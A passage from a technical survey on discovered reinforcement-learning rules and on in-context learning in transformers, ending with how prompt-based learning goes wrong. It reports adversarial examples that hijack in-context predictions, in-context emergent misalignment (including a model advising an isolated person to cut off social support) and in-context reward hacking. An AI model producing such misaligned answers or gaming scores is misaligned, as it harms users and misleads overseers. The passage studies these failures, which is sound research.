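L(θ) = KL(π̂ ‖ π) + KL(ŷ ‖ y) + KL(ẑ ‖ z) + L_aux

averaged over the recorded steps, where L_aux trains q and p. A target policy that gives an action a probability of 0.6 will pull an agent that currently gives it 0.5 toward choosing it more often. The meta-network can also use y and z from later steps to set targets for earlier ones, which makes bootstrapping possible without anyone having specified what to bootstrap.

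*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) reports that the rule contains two recurrent networks. A 256-unit network processes stretches of experience, and a 128-unit network keeps a memory throughout the agent's training run, so the targets can depend on how training has gone so far. The rule's weights η stay fixed after discovery, but its behavior can still change during a run.

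The outer loop needs to know how η affects the return J of the trained agents. By the chain rule,

dJ/dη = (dθ/dη)ᵀ dJ/dθ

The second factor is an ordinary RL gradient. The first requires backpropagation through the agent's updates, and the outer loop computes it over a sliding window of 20 updates. This keeps the calculation manageable but introduces the bias of short unrolls, since DiscoRL's agents trained for 20 million to 200 million steps.

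### Results and what the predictions track

The first rule, Disco57, was discovered from agents' experience on the 57 games of the Atari benchmark. Its interquartile mean on those games was 13.86, higher than that of any earlier hand-designed rule. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores, which are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human reference gets 1. The agents in this test started from scratch, but the outer loop had optimized the rule on the same 57 games, so the figure does not measure meta-generalization.

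Better evidence comes from environments outside the outer loop. Disco57 also worked well on ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, on Crafter, a survival game, and on the dungeon game NetHack. The images and available actions in these games differ greatly from Atari's. Oh and colleagues report that the rule also works for agents with many more weights than the agents used to discover it.

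The second rule, Disco103, added ProcGen and the 3D environments of DMLab-30 to the outer loop and was stronger overall. Because ProcGen was now used for discovery, results on it no longer test transfer, and the evidence of better generalization has to come from Crafter, NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. The same discovery method run on grid worlds produced a rule that was much weaker on Atari. LPG had shown that toy environments can produce a rule that works on Atari, but a strong rule seems to need complex environments in the outer loop. These also take a lot of compute. Discovering Disco103 took 2,048 of Google's TPU cores for 60 hours.

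The team also examined what y and z had come to represent. The predictions identified upcoming events on moderate time scales, including large rewards and changes in the future entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over actions. An ordinary value function adds up expected rewards and does not represent either separately. A rule with access to future entropy could, for example, treat a state differently when the agent is about to become uncertain, but the presence of this information in a prediction does not prove that the rule uses it that way.

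In this analysis, the team explained the predictions of Disco57, as Luo notes, but Google DeepMind publicly released the weights of a different rule, Disco103. The two rules come from the same method and might work similarly.

### Tests on small tasks

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used the released weights as a reference in an attempt to discover a rule more cheaply. GREMLIN follows DiscoRL's procedure but replaces human-designed games with 16 random neural networks that determine how the state changes and which actions earn rewards. Discovery took about 616 GPU-hours. Gaspard then trained new agents on six familiar tasks for four million steps each and compared the rules with DQN, a hand-designed method from 2015 that learns the value of each action. These are the average returns of five agents:

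| Task | GREMLIN before meta-training | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 lost to a much older method on four of six tasks. It led on Seaquest and Qbert, but the Seaquest lead is well within the variation between agents, so only Qbert is a reasonably clear win. On Breakout, it barely beat a rule with random weights, even though Breakout was among the Atari games the outer loop had trained it on.

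Disco103 was discovered under very different conditions. DiscoRL's Atari agents had large image networks and trained for much longer, while Gaspard's had a small network that read the console's 128 bytes of memory. Disco103 was still improving on some tasks when training ended, and its Qbert score rose from 327 at 500,000 steps to 874 at four million. In the final test, DQN agents also played their highest-valued action, whereas the others sampled actions from their policies. The experiment therefore does not contradict the Atari record, but it does show that a rule's rank on large benchmarks may not hold for small models and short runs, even on the same games.

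Meta-training GREMLIN improved the average score on all 26 games that Gaspard tested, including 10 that the outer loop had not used. On Space Invaders, however, three agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34, which is worse than with the random rule. There was only one discovery run, so nobody knows how often the method would succeed.

Luo tested Disco103 on even simpler games. In Catch, where a paddle has to meet a falling ball, Disco103 kept at least 80% of the possible improvement over random play when Luo multiplied all rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. On a longer version of the game, the usable range shrank from a factor of a million to a factor of a thousand.

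Luo also reversed the effect of the actions halfway through training, and found that which agent recovered better depended on DQN's buffer of stored experience. With a buffer of 100,000 steps, DQN trailed Disco103 by 0.516 in the area under the learning curve. All 87,000 steps from before the reversal were still in the buffer at the switch, so DQN kept learning the wrong response from them. With a buffer of 28,672 steps, the same size as Disco103's, DQN led by 0.090, and emptying its buffer at the switch increased its lead to 0.315.

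Finally, all 30 of Luo's runs on the full Atari game Pong stayed near the lowest possible score. After a million steps, the first layer of the agent's network output zero for every test image. Luo attributes the failure to the setup and does not count it as a test of the rule's memory. It still matters to users because it shows that even a rule meta-trained on Pong needs a suitable agent.

### Tests with learning partners

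DiscoRL's agents learned alone, in environments whose rules did not change. When an agent's partner is also learning, the same action can have different results over time. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 in this setting and examined which members of a team were responsible for its progress.

They saved the agent and its partner before and after training and tested all four combinations. Let J(F, P) be the average return of agent F with partner P. The team's gain is J(F after, P after) − J(F before, P before), and the agent's own gain is J(F after, P before) − J(F before, P before). In a task where robots navigate to separate goals, the team gained 1.066, but the agent's own score fell by 0.119. The remaining 1.185 came from the partner's learning and from how well the two had adapted to each other. Judged by the team score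 alone, the agent would have seemed to be learning well.

The swap is a good design because it isolates the agent without changing the task. But the original partner was untrained, and an agent that has learned to work with a competent partner may do worse with an incompetent one without having lost any useful skill. In Luo and Li's more informative test, with ten unfamiliar partners, the agent's average score changed by −0.036 (95% confidence interval −0.111 to 0.019). The evidence that the agent had gained nothing it could use with others is therefore stronger than the evidence that it had become worse.

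The problem also went away with more training. With eight times as much, the Disco103 agent gained 1.383 with unfamiliar partners, more than the 1.249 of MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents. But with those partners, all the robots reached their goals in only 46% of episodes for Disco103, compared with 95% for MAPPO. Disco103 could earn a higher return while succeeding much less often because the reward gives credit for getting closer to the goal. Hidden dependence on a partner is also not unique to discovered rules. In a task where robots fly in formation, the team's gain exceeded the gain with unfamiliar partners by 0.649 for Disco103 and by 1.210 for MAPPO.

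Luo and Li found a more surprising pattern in Overcooked, a game about making soup in a cramped kitchen. Agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.5 with their own partners and 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while agents trained with Disco103 scored 2.8 and 10.0. They conclude that Disco103 agents stay flexible while MAPPO agents develop rigid habits, and the MAPPO agents did block their partners much more often. However, both scores with unfamiliar partners had fallen during training, from about 12.8 for MAPPO and 13.3 for Disco103. An untrained agent that mostly kept out of the way did better with unfamiliar partners than either. Since the Disco103 agents had also learned little about making soup with their own partners, some of their advantage probably comes from having changed less during training.

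The study has 12 matched training runs for each main comparison, and a search over learning rates and exploration settings barely changed Disco103's results. But Disco103 and MAPPO also differ in their networks and in how they store experience, so the learning rule may not explain every difference in their results. The paper's explanation of the mechanism needs particular caution because it gives the maximum entropy of a prediction with 600 categories as 8.485, when the correct value is the natural logarithm of 600, about 6.4.

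### Which form should a discovered rule take?

LPG and DiscoRL are neural networks, DPO is a formula, and the rules from Sygkounas and colleagues' language-model search are code. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared several ways of producing such rules. They trained networks directly, copied the trained networks into new ones, fitted formulas to them, and asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose code. This is their overall assessment:

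| Method | New experience needed | Interpretability | Ability to handle complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a network | High | Bad | Best |
| Copy it into a network of the same size | None | Bad | Good |
| Copy it into a smaller network | None | Bad | Good |
| Fit a formula to it | None | Medium | Bad |
| Ask a language model for code | Low | Good | Medium |

The best method depended on the rule. For drift functions like the one behind DPO, the language model's proposals did worst on the meta-training tasks and best on new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO. For OPEN, a learned RL optimizer with many more inputs, the proposals and the fitted formulas both failed badly. When OPEN also had a memory, the language model's code beat the trained network on new tasks, but it was almost identical to Adam.

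Chen and colleagues, who discovered Lion, suggested that symbolic rules should generalize better than networks, but Goldie and colleagues found little support for this. Some fitted formulas produced invalid numbers in new environments. Copying a network into another of the same size was more useful, since it sometimes improved generalization and required no new experience.

These comparisons are rough because each rule came from a single meta-training run, the interpretability ratings are subjective, and the language model's rules benefited from settings tuned for each test environment. A current language model might also handle OPEN's inputs better than o3-mini did.

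A more basic obstacle to fitting a formula is that the number of candidate formulas grows exponentially with their length. Goldie and colleagues did not try to fit one to LPG. Their version takes 19 inputs at each step, so a formula covering 20 steps would have needed about 380 variables. Lu and colleagues could extract DPO because their network depended on only two quantities, r and A, and they could plot everything it did. Disco103 takes prediction vectors of 600 numbers as input and carries a memory throughout training, so neither a plot nor a fitted formula is likely to capture it.

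## In-context learning as a learning algorithm inside a model

The rules in the previous sections came from outer loops that people built to find them. Language models also learn from examples in a prompt, although their developers trained them mainly to predict text. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) give the example of a prompt that pairs *maison* with *house* and *chat* with *cat*, then ends with *chien*, and the model answers *dog*. This is in-context learning, but a model that already knows French may have learned from the two examples only that it should translate.

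### How attention works

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector e and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An attention layer computes three new vectors from each one: a query q = W_Q e, a key k = W_K e and a value v = W_V e. To update a token's vector, the layer takes the dot product of the token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by a matrix P and adds it to the token's vector. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel, and an MLP then processes each token's vector separately. The matrices are learned in pretraining and do not change while the model processes a prompt, but the attention weights depend on the prompt.

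Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the dot products directly:

e ← e + P Σ v(i) (k(i)·q)

### Pretraining as an outer loop

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss at predicting each token from the ones before it. Text often repeats a pattern, as in a French–English glossary, where a model can predict the fiftieth entry better if it has picked up the format from the first few. Gradient descent therefore favors weights that let the model find patterns in earlier tokens and apply them to later ones.

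This gives pretraining the same two loops as meta-training. The inner loop is one pass through a text, during which only the activations change. The outer loop is gradient descent on the weights, and the meta-objective is the average loss over all positions. Unlike VeLO's meta-training, pretraining doesn't train a separate network to produce updates, so any learning rule that emerges isn't separate from the rest of the model.

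Researchers usually study the inner loop using problems whose best solution they know, rather than text. For each prompt, they draw a random function f and train a small transformer to predict f(x) for each new input x from the preceding input-output pairs. These experiments show what a transformer can learn when trained only on such problems. Text is much less regular, so a language model might learn something different.

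### One attention layer as one gradient step

The central result comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Suppose a prompt contains N pairs of an input x(i) and an output y(i), and a linear model W should predict y from x. The loss is the mean of half the squared errors:

L(W) = 1/(2N) Σ ‖W x(i) − y(i)‖²

One gradient step from the starting weights W₀, with step size η, changes them by

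ΔW = (η/N) Σ (y(i) − W₀x(i)) x(i)ᵀ

The updated model's prediction for a new input x is then

(W₀ + ΔW) x = W₀x + (η/N) Σ (y(i) − W₀x(i)) (x(i)·x)

The last sum has the same form as linear attention. The key is an example's input, the query is the new input, and the value is the starting model's error on that example. A layer that computes these keys, queries and values and multiplies the resulting sum by η/N therefore makes the same prediction as a model that has taken one gradient step.

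The required matrices are simple if each token holds both x and y. W_K and W_Q keep x and delete y, W_V computes W₀x − y, and P multiplies by η/N. The value W₀x − y has the opposite sign from the one in the formula, so the new input's token starts with −W₀x in place of y, and the model flips the sign of the final result.

For a worked example, take two pairs, a new input of (1, 1), starting weights of zero and a step size of 2. The factor η/N is then 1:

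| Input | Output | Error of the starting model | Dot product with (1, 1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The contributions add up to a prediction of 1. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights from (0, 0) to (2, −1), and the dot product of these weights with (1, 1) is also 1. The attention layer makes the same prediction without computing the new weights.

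One step is enough here because the loss has a curvature of 1/2 in both directions. A step size of 2 makes the factor 1 − ηλ from the first section zero in both, so the step lands exactly on the minimum. With a step size of 1, the prediction would be only 0.5. When the curvature differs between directions, no single step size makes the factor zero in all of them, and the model needs several steps. Stacking K attention layers provides K steps.

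### What small transformers learn to do

The derivation proves only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on random linear functions, with ten examples per prompt and ten numbers per input. They compared it with a single gradient step at the best fixed step size. The two had the same loss and almost identical predictions. After a correction for scale, the trained matrices matched the constructed ones. Both methods also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training, which is good evidence that they use the same algorithm.

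*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves part of this. For one linear attention layer and this kind of regression data, the weights that minimize pretraining loss carry out one step of gradient descent. For a one-layer linear transformer that predicts the next item in a sequence, *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) gives a condition on the data under which training produces gradient descent, and finds that training generally produces something else when the condition fails.

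In experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, a single layer of ordinary softmax attention could not match a gradient step. Two heads can come close if one subtracts the distortion that softmax adds to the other. When inputs and outputs were in separate tokens, as in real text, a two-layer model used its first layer to copy each output next to its input and its second to take one gradient step, but training took about ten times as long.

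Garg and colleagues tested a more realistic transformer, with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, on linear functions of 20 numbers. Least squares, which finds the coefficients with the smallest total squared error, solves such a problem exactly after 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memorization cannot explain this, because even the closest of the 32 million functions the model saw in training would have given an error of about 0.2 on a new function. Similar models also learned small neural networks and decision trees from their prompts, and on decision trees they beat standard tree-learning methods.

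The model performed almost as well after training on only 10,000 different functions. With very few training tasks, a model can lose this ability as training continues. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a kernel method trained on 16 regression tasks. The method, which does not learn its own features, first learned the average task, then an approach that generalized to new tasks, and finally the 16 tasks themselves. Its error on the training tasks fell throughout, so that error alone would not have shown when it stopped generalizing.

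Garg and colleagues measured how well a transformer learns but did not identify its algorithm. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared trained transformers with several known methods. One was ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the squared errors and has the solution

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs and y lists the outputs. In the worked example, λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares, with weights of (2, −1) and a prediction of 1. With λ = 1, the weights shrink to (1, −0.5) and the prediction is 0.5.

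When the examples contained no noise, a 16-layer transformer's predictions were almost exactly those of least squares. With noise, they matched ridge regression, and the best-fitting λ was the one statistical theory recommends for that amount of noise. The models also had an implicit bias toward small weights. If a prompt contains only the first pair from the worked example, any weights (2, b) fit it, so the prediction for (1, 1) could be any number. Least squares conventionally uses the smallest weights that fit, which means b = 0 and a prediction of 2. The transformers' predictions matched this choice, probably because small weights were the most likely in their training data.

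The closest known method depended on the type of model and its depth:

| Study | Trained model | Closest method |
|---|---|---|
| von Oswald and colleagues | One linear attention layer | One gradient step, almost exactly |
| von Oswald and colleagues | Five linear attention layers | Five steps of an improved gradient descent |
| Akyürek and colleagues | One full transformer layer | One gradient step, but a poor match |
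| Akyürek and colleagues | Two to four full layers | Ridge regression |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Eight or more full layers | Least squares |

The improved gradient descent in the second row transforms the inputs before each step, which evens out the curvature and lets the loss fall faster. The results in the table are compatible because a good optimizer, given enough steps on a linear problem, reaches the least-squares solution. This makes similar predictions weak evidence about the steps inside a deep model. Akyürek and colleagues therefore also trained small networks, called probes, to read quantities from the transformer's activations. The probes could recover Xᵀy from about layer 7 and the solution w from about layer 12, the order in which the formula computes them. But probes can recover a quantity that the model does not use.

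### Learning to optimize by predicting sequences

Those models were all trained on prompts made of examples and a question. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues moved closer to language modeling by training transformers only to predict the next vector in a sequence. In the simplest sequences, a hidden matrix set how each vector depended on the previous one, and the model had to infer this relationship from the sequence.

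The first layer learned to combine each vector with the one before it, forming input-output pairs. Later layers behaved like an optimizer working on those pairs. Models with three and seven layers had almost the same errors as three and seven steps of the researchers' theoretical optimizer, which they had tuned for accuracy, not to imitate the transformers. When the vectors were long enough, replacing a softmax attention layer after the first with a linear one had little effect on the loss.

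The paper calls the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is the squared prediction error on one sequence, which is much narrower than a goal about the world.

The same models could do linear regression from examples, although they had never trained on it. They did it imperfectly because the first layer paired every vector with the next one, as it had learned to do on the training sequences. Given the sequence (1, 0), 2, (0, 1), −1, such a model treats 2 as the correct output for (1, 0), but also (0, 1) as the correct output for 2. These false pairs made the error rise before it fell, and kept it above the best possible level.

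### The dispute over language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that these results are weak evidence about real language models, because showing that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent doesn't show that pretraining on text produces such weights. They tested the claim about pretraining mainly on LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights.

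Shen and colleagues' best argument concerns the order of examples. A gradient step on all the examples at once cannot depend on their order, because swapping examples leaves the sum unchanged, as it does for the two pairs in the worked example. When they gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from a news-classification task in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed with the order. The probabilities varied more than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples with Adam or stochastic gradient descent, which process examples in sequence and so can depend on order. The dependence on order rules out an exact match between the model's in-context learning and full-batch gradient descent, and the greater variation makes a match with the two sequential methods unlikely.

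The ten most probable tokens after in-context learning and after fine-tuning overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. In-context learning generally did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples. On the news task, fine-tuning on eight examples reached only 42% accuracy, and 512 examples raised it to 69%.

Most of the fine-tuning runs changed the whole model, and all ran for 200 passes through the examples. The theory proposes a much smaller change, about one step per layer on a simple model encoded in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by fine-tuning a single matrix in one layer, but they could not search every part of the network. Their results are therefore strong evidence that in-context learning differs from ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against a small gradient-based learner somewhere inside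 the model.

They also object that the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMA's size, while the real matrices are much denser. This objection is less convincing, because many different pairs of matrices give the same attention scores, and only their product has to match the construction. They also found that the in-context accuracy of another model, GPT-J, barely changed over a stretch of pretraining in which its weights changed steadily, so any explanation has to work for a large family of weights.

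*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes the idea that each layer performs one gradient step as "still-debated", and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, also treats the mechanism of in-context learning as unsolved.

Recent work has extended the idea to reinforcement learning (RL). When a prompt includes a model's earlier answers and their scores, the model often improves on them. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, prove that attention can combine such examples in proportion to their scores, much as a standard RL rule weights actions by their rewards. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions, so this result too is about what transformers can do.

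### Recognizing a task or learning it

Another explanation is that the examples in a prompt mostly help a model identify a task it can already solve with knowledge from pretraining. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) calls this task recognition. In task learning, the model instead gets the solution from the examples themselves.

Researchers can separate recognizing a task from learning it by changing the labels in a prompt. Suppose the examples are film reviews labeled *positive* or *negative*. If the labels are random, the model can still recognize that the task is to judge sentiment, but it can't learn the correct labels from the examples. If the researchers consistently replace each label with its own arbitrary symbol, the model has to learn from the examples what each symbol means.

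Random labels hardly reduce performance on some text tasks, as *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025) notes in a review of earlier work. This suggests that models often rely on recognition. However, *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) found that larger models and more examples improved performance with arbitrary symbols but not with random labels. With more than 16 examples, the largest model performed better with symbols than with random labels. Evidence from small models that prompts only trigger recall may therefore not apply to larger ones.

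The two abilities also seem to use different parts of a model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate attention heads for each and tests whether the heads work independently by disabling them, including on prompts with flipped labels.

Even when a model's answer depends on the examples in its prompt, the model may only be copying. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses a test with made-up words whose endings depend on two properties. For example, big things might take the ending *-ka* and small ones *-tu*, followed by *-lo* for red and *-mi* for blue. The prompt contains three of the four combinations, and the model has to produce the fourth, small and blue. A model that copies the most similar example will get one of the two endings wrong, while a model that combines the examples will answer *-tu-mi*. The paper reports that different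 aspects of in-context learning develop on different schedules during training, so a rise in ordinary accuracy does not show which of them has improved.

The clearest evidence that current language models go beyond recall comes from tasks based on invented material. *CL-bench* (2026) includes fictional legal systems and asks models to extract laws from experimental data. Models solve some of these tasks even though they could not have memorized the rules in pretraining. They still use general reasoning skills from pretraining, so success doesn't mean the prompt taught them everything they needed. We also can't tell from their success which algorithm they used.

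Task learning matters for safety because a model that can learn an unfamiliar rule from a prompt can also learn a harmful one, even one that was not in its pretraining data.

### A prompt as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found an exact way to describe a prompt's effect as a weight change, without assuming linear attention. In a transformer, the output of attention goes into an MLP, whose first step multiplies it by a matrix W. Let a be the attention output for a token on its own and a′ its output when the prompt is present. Adding

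ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

to W has the same effect as the prompt, because (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. For example, if W is the single row (3, 2), a is (1, 0) and a′ is (1, 1), then Wa′ is 5. The formula gives ΔW = (2, 0), and the new row (5, 2) multiplied by a is also 5. Dherin and colleagues extend the result to full transformers with many layers.

The model never computes this weight change, which is different for every token. The equation holds for any prompt, even in an untrained network with random weights, so it is not by itself evidence that a model has learned anything. Dherin and colleagues show that the successive changes, as the prompt gets longer, can be written as gradient steps, but they point out that this is true of any sequence of additive updates if one chooses the loss to fit.

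Their experiments are better evidence of learning. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit weight changes pointed in nearly the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples. This supports the gradient-descent account for small regression models, but they did not run the comparison on a language model.

They also combined the changes for up to 100 different inputs into one fixed change that approximated the prompt's effect on new inputs. If this worked in a language model, people could examine a table of numbers to see what the model had learned from a prompt. So far, they have shown this only in a single-layer transformer trained on linear regression.

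### Layers with a built-in learner

Some architectures include an inner learner on purpose. Instead of keeping every earlier token in memory, as softmax attention does, their layers keep a matrix G that maps keys to values and update it at each token. Researchers call such a matrix fast weights, because it changes while the model reads. Linear attention simply adds vkᵀ to it. DeltaNet uses the delta rule, the same hand-designed rule that Chalmers's search rediscovered:

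G ← G + β(v − Gk)kᵀ

This is one gradient step on the squared error for the latest token, with step size β.

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, replaced this single step with a full solution. Their layer finds the matrix that best maps all the keys so far to their values, with a small penalty Λ on large weights. It needs to store only two running sums:

G ← γG + βvkᵀ and H ← γH + βkkᵀ

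The layer's output for a query q is G(H + Λ)⁻¹q, which is ridge regression again. The model sets β and γ for each token, and a γ below 1 makes the layer gradually forget older tokens.

Suppose the key 1 appears twice, each time with the value 2, and the layer then has to recall the value for that key. The correct answer is 2. With no forgetting, the layers give these answers:

| Layer | After one appearance | After two |
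|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, β = 1 | 2 | 4 |
| DeltaNet, β = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| MesaNet, β = 1 and Λ = 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.99 |

Linear attention counts the repeated example twice, DeltaNet approaches the answer gradually, and MesaNet gets close at once.

An earlier version of the layer, from the 2023 paper on mesa-optimization, had to process tokens one at a time and was too slow to train at scale. The new version finds its solution with the conjugate gradient method, which can process many tokens in parallel. Von Oswald and colleagues trained MesaNets with up to a billion weights on ordinary text and compared them with models that differed only in this type of layer. These are accuracies in percent for the largest models:

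| Test | Gated DeltaNet | MesaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that needs a longer context | 44.84 | 45.03 | 45.54 |
| Recalling facts from the prompt | 39.54 | 41.79 | 52.27 |
| Unscrambling words after 100 examples | 8.90 | 10.10 | 6.98 |

Gated DeltaNet is a version of DeltaNet that can forget. MesaNet beat it on all three tests and learned to unscramble words better than the transformer did. MesaNet was much worse than the transformer at recall, probably because it has to compress the whole prompt into matrices of fixed size. It predicted tokens better than the transformer early in a text but worse later.

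The main drawback is the computation needed during use, since each layer has to solve a new problem at every token. The standard setting used 30 solver steps. Stopping as soon as the solution was accurate enough reduced this to about nine on average, with no loss of performance.

*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tested whether ordinary gradient descent adds anything to what models already learn from their context. It updated the weights of open models with 2 to 30 billion weights as the models read books. These updates cut the loss of softmax models by 5–8%, and the updated models beat frozen ones that had 32,000 tokens of context. For hybrid models with Gated DeltaNet layers, the gain was only 0.3–0.8% at the best step size, and larger steps made the models worse.

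In-context learning in the softmax models therefore missed some of what gradient descent could learn from the same book. The hybrids gained less, possibly because their built-in learner had already learned part of this, although their training may also differ from that of the other models.

A built-in learner is easier to examine than one that emerges in pretraining, because its update rule is in the code. For example, each built-in learning layer in MesaNet is known to minimize a squared error. But pretraining still determines the keys, values and queries, so an examiner would have to find out what each layer has learned to predict and what inputs it uses to predict it.

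## How learning from the prompt goes wrong

Developers who train a model's weights choose the data, can test the result before release, and can examine the weights afterwards. In-context learning offers none of these protections. Anyone who can put text into a prompt supplies training data, including the writer of a web page the model retrieves or another agent that shares its code. The learning happens while the model is in use, so nobody can test the result in advance. A transcript may survive, but what the model learned existed only in temporary activations.

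### One altered example can set the answer

A single linear attention layer can make the same prediction as one gradient step on the examples in its prompt. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues proved in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) that an attacker can exploit this algorithm to make a trained one-layer linear transformer give any answer by replacing one example.

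The attack works because the prediction is a sum with one term per example, and nothing limits the size of a term. In the worked example from the previous section, the pairs (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1 contributed 2 and −1 to the prediction for the input (1, 1). An attacker who wants a prediction of 100 has to raise the second contribution to 98, either by changing the label from −1 to 98 or by keeping the label and changing the input to (0, −98). The attack also works on longer prompts. The layer averages over its M examples, so the attacker only needs a term M times as large. Since the attacker can change the label and leave the input as it was, a filter that checks only inputs would miss the change.

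Classical regression has the same weakness. Least squares has no way to discard an outlier either. But the altered inputs that control it can be different ones:

| Second example | Prediction of one gradient step | Prediction of least squares |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) → −1, unaltered | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) → 98 | 100 | 100 |
| (0, −98) → −1 | 100 | 2.01 |
| (0, −1/98) → −1 | 2.01 | 100 |

The two methods agree on the original data, and nobody could tell them apart from those predictions. The last two rows separate them.

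Anwar and colleagues also attacked deeper, GPT-2-style transformers trained on linear regression with 40 examples per prompt. No formula gives the right alteration for these models, so the researchers found it by gradient descent on the examples, which requires access to the model's weights. Changing one input was enough to bring an eight-layer model's predictions close to the target, while attacks on labels usually had to change several labels. Adding layers did not consistently make the models safer. Longer prompts helped when the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but not when the attacker could alter a fixed share.

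### Equal accuracy does not mean the same algorithm

Anwar and colleagues then used the attacks to compare algorithms. If two models learn in the same way, altered examples that force one to give a chosen answer should force the other to give it too.

The attack designed for a single gradient step made the GPT-2-style models less accurate but did not move their predictions to the target, so they probably do not run that algorithm. Least squares was a more plausible match, since Akyürek and colleagues had found that deep transformers predict almost the same values as least squares on clean data. However, on examples that hijacked the transformers, least squares made very different predictions. The two disagreed less on examples designed to hijack least squares, at least for some of the transformers. The transformers therefore seem to have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

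More surprisingly, attacks transferred well between transformers with three or six layers but poorly between larger ones, even when the two models differed only in the random seed used for training. These larger models had similar accuracy on ordinary prompts. An auditor who has worked out how one of them learns therefore can't assume that the explanation holds for another model trained the same way.

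This is good evidence that you cannot tell which learning algorithm a model uses from its accuracy on clean data. It is weaker evidence about what the algorithms are because, as Anwar and colleagues point out, two models could use the same kind of algorithm with different parameters and still have different weaknesses.

### Bad advice that spreads to other topics

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow bad behavior can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues found that examples in a prompt can have the same effect without changing the weights. They attribute this to a conflict between being safe and following the context, and found that instructing the model to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

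In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated when this happens. They put eight examples of reckless financial advice into a prompt for Gemini 3.1 Pro, then asked one of 64 other questions. A second language model scored the answers, and human raters who did not know the conditions largely agreed with it. Across ten sets of examples, 30.6% of the answers were misaligned, and with advice about extreme sports instead, 32.3% were. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad, and the model recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt.

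When the same bad advice appeared as excerpts from documents, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Liu and colleagues tried several other presentations of one set of financial examples:

| Presentation of the same advice | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Questions with the assistant's replies | 37.5 |
| The same, labeled as negative examples | 0 |
| Documents to consult | 0 |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue in their style | 68.0 |
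| Log of the assistant's replies | 3.9 |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in its style | 52.3 |

Telling the model to continue in the style of safe documents produced no misaligned answers, so the effect needs both harmful content and a cue to imitate it. A plain description of a reckless character also worked in place of the examples. This suggests that the examples mostly select behavior the model could already produce, which is closer to recognizing a task than to learning one.

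The effect depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 was also susceptible, with a gap of 10.9 percentage points between examples and documents in finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap. Gemini's effect was strongest with two to eight examples and faded in longer prompts as the model refused more often. In other settings, however, a long prompt with many examples can weaken a model's safety training.

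### Reward hacking within a conversation

A model can learn from bad examples that it generated itself, without anyone planting them. When an agent attempts a task, gets a score and tries again, its earlier attempts are in the prompt. It can learn from them how to raise the score without doing the task well, which researchers call in-context reward hacking.

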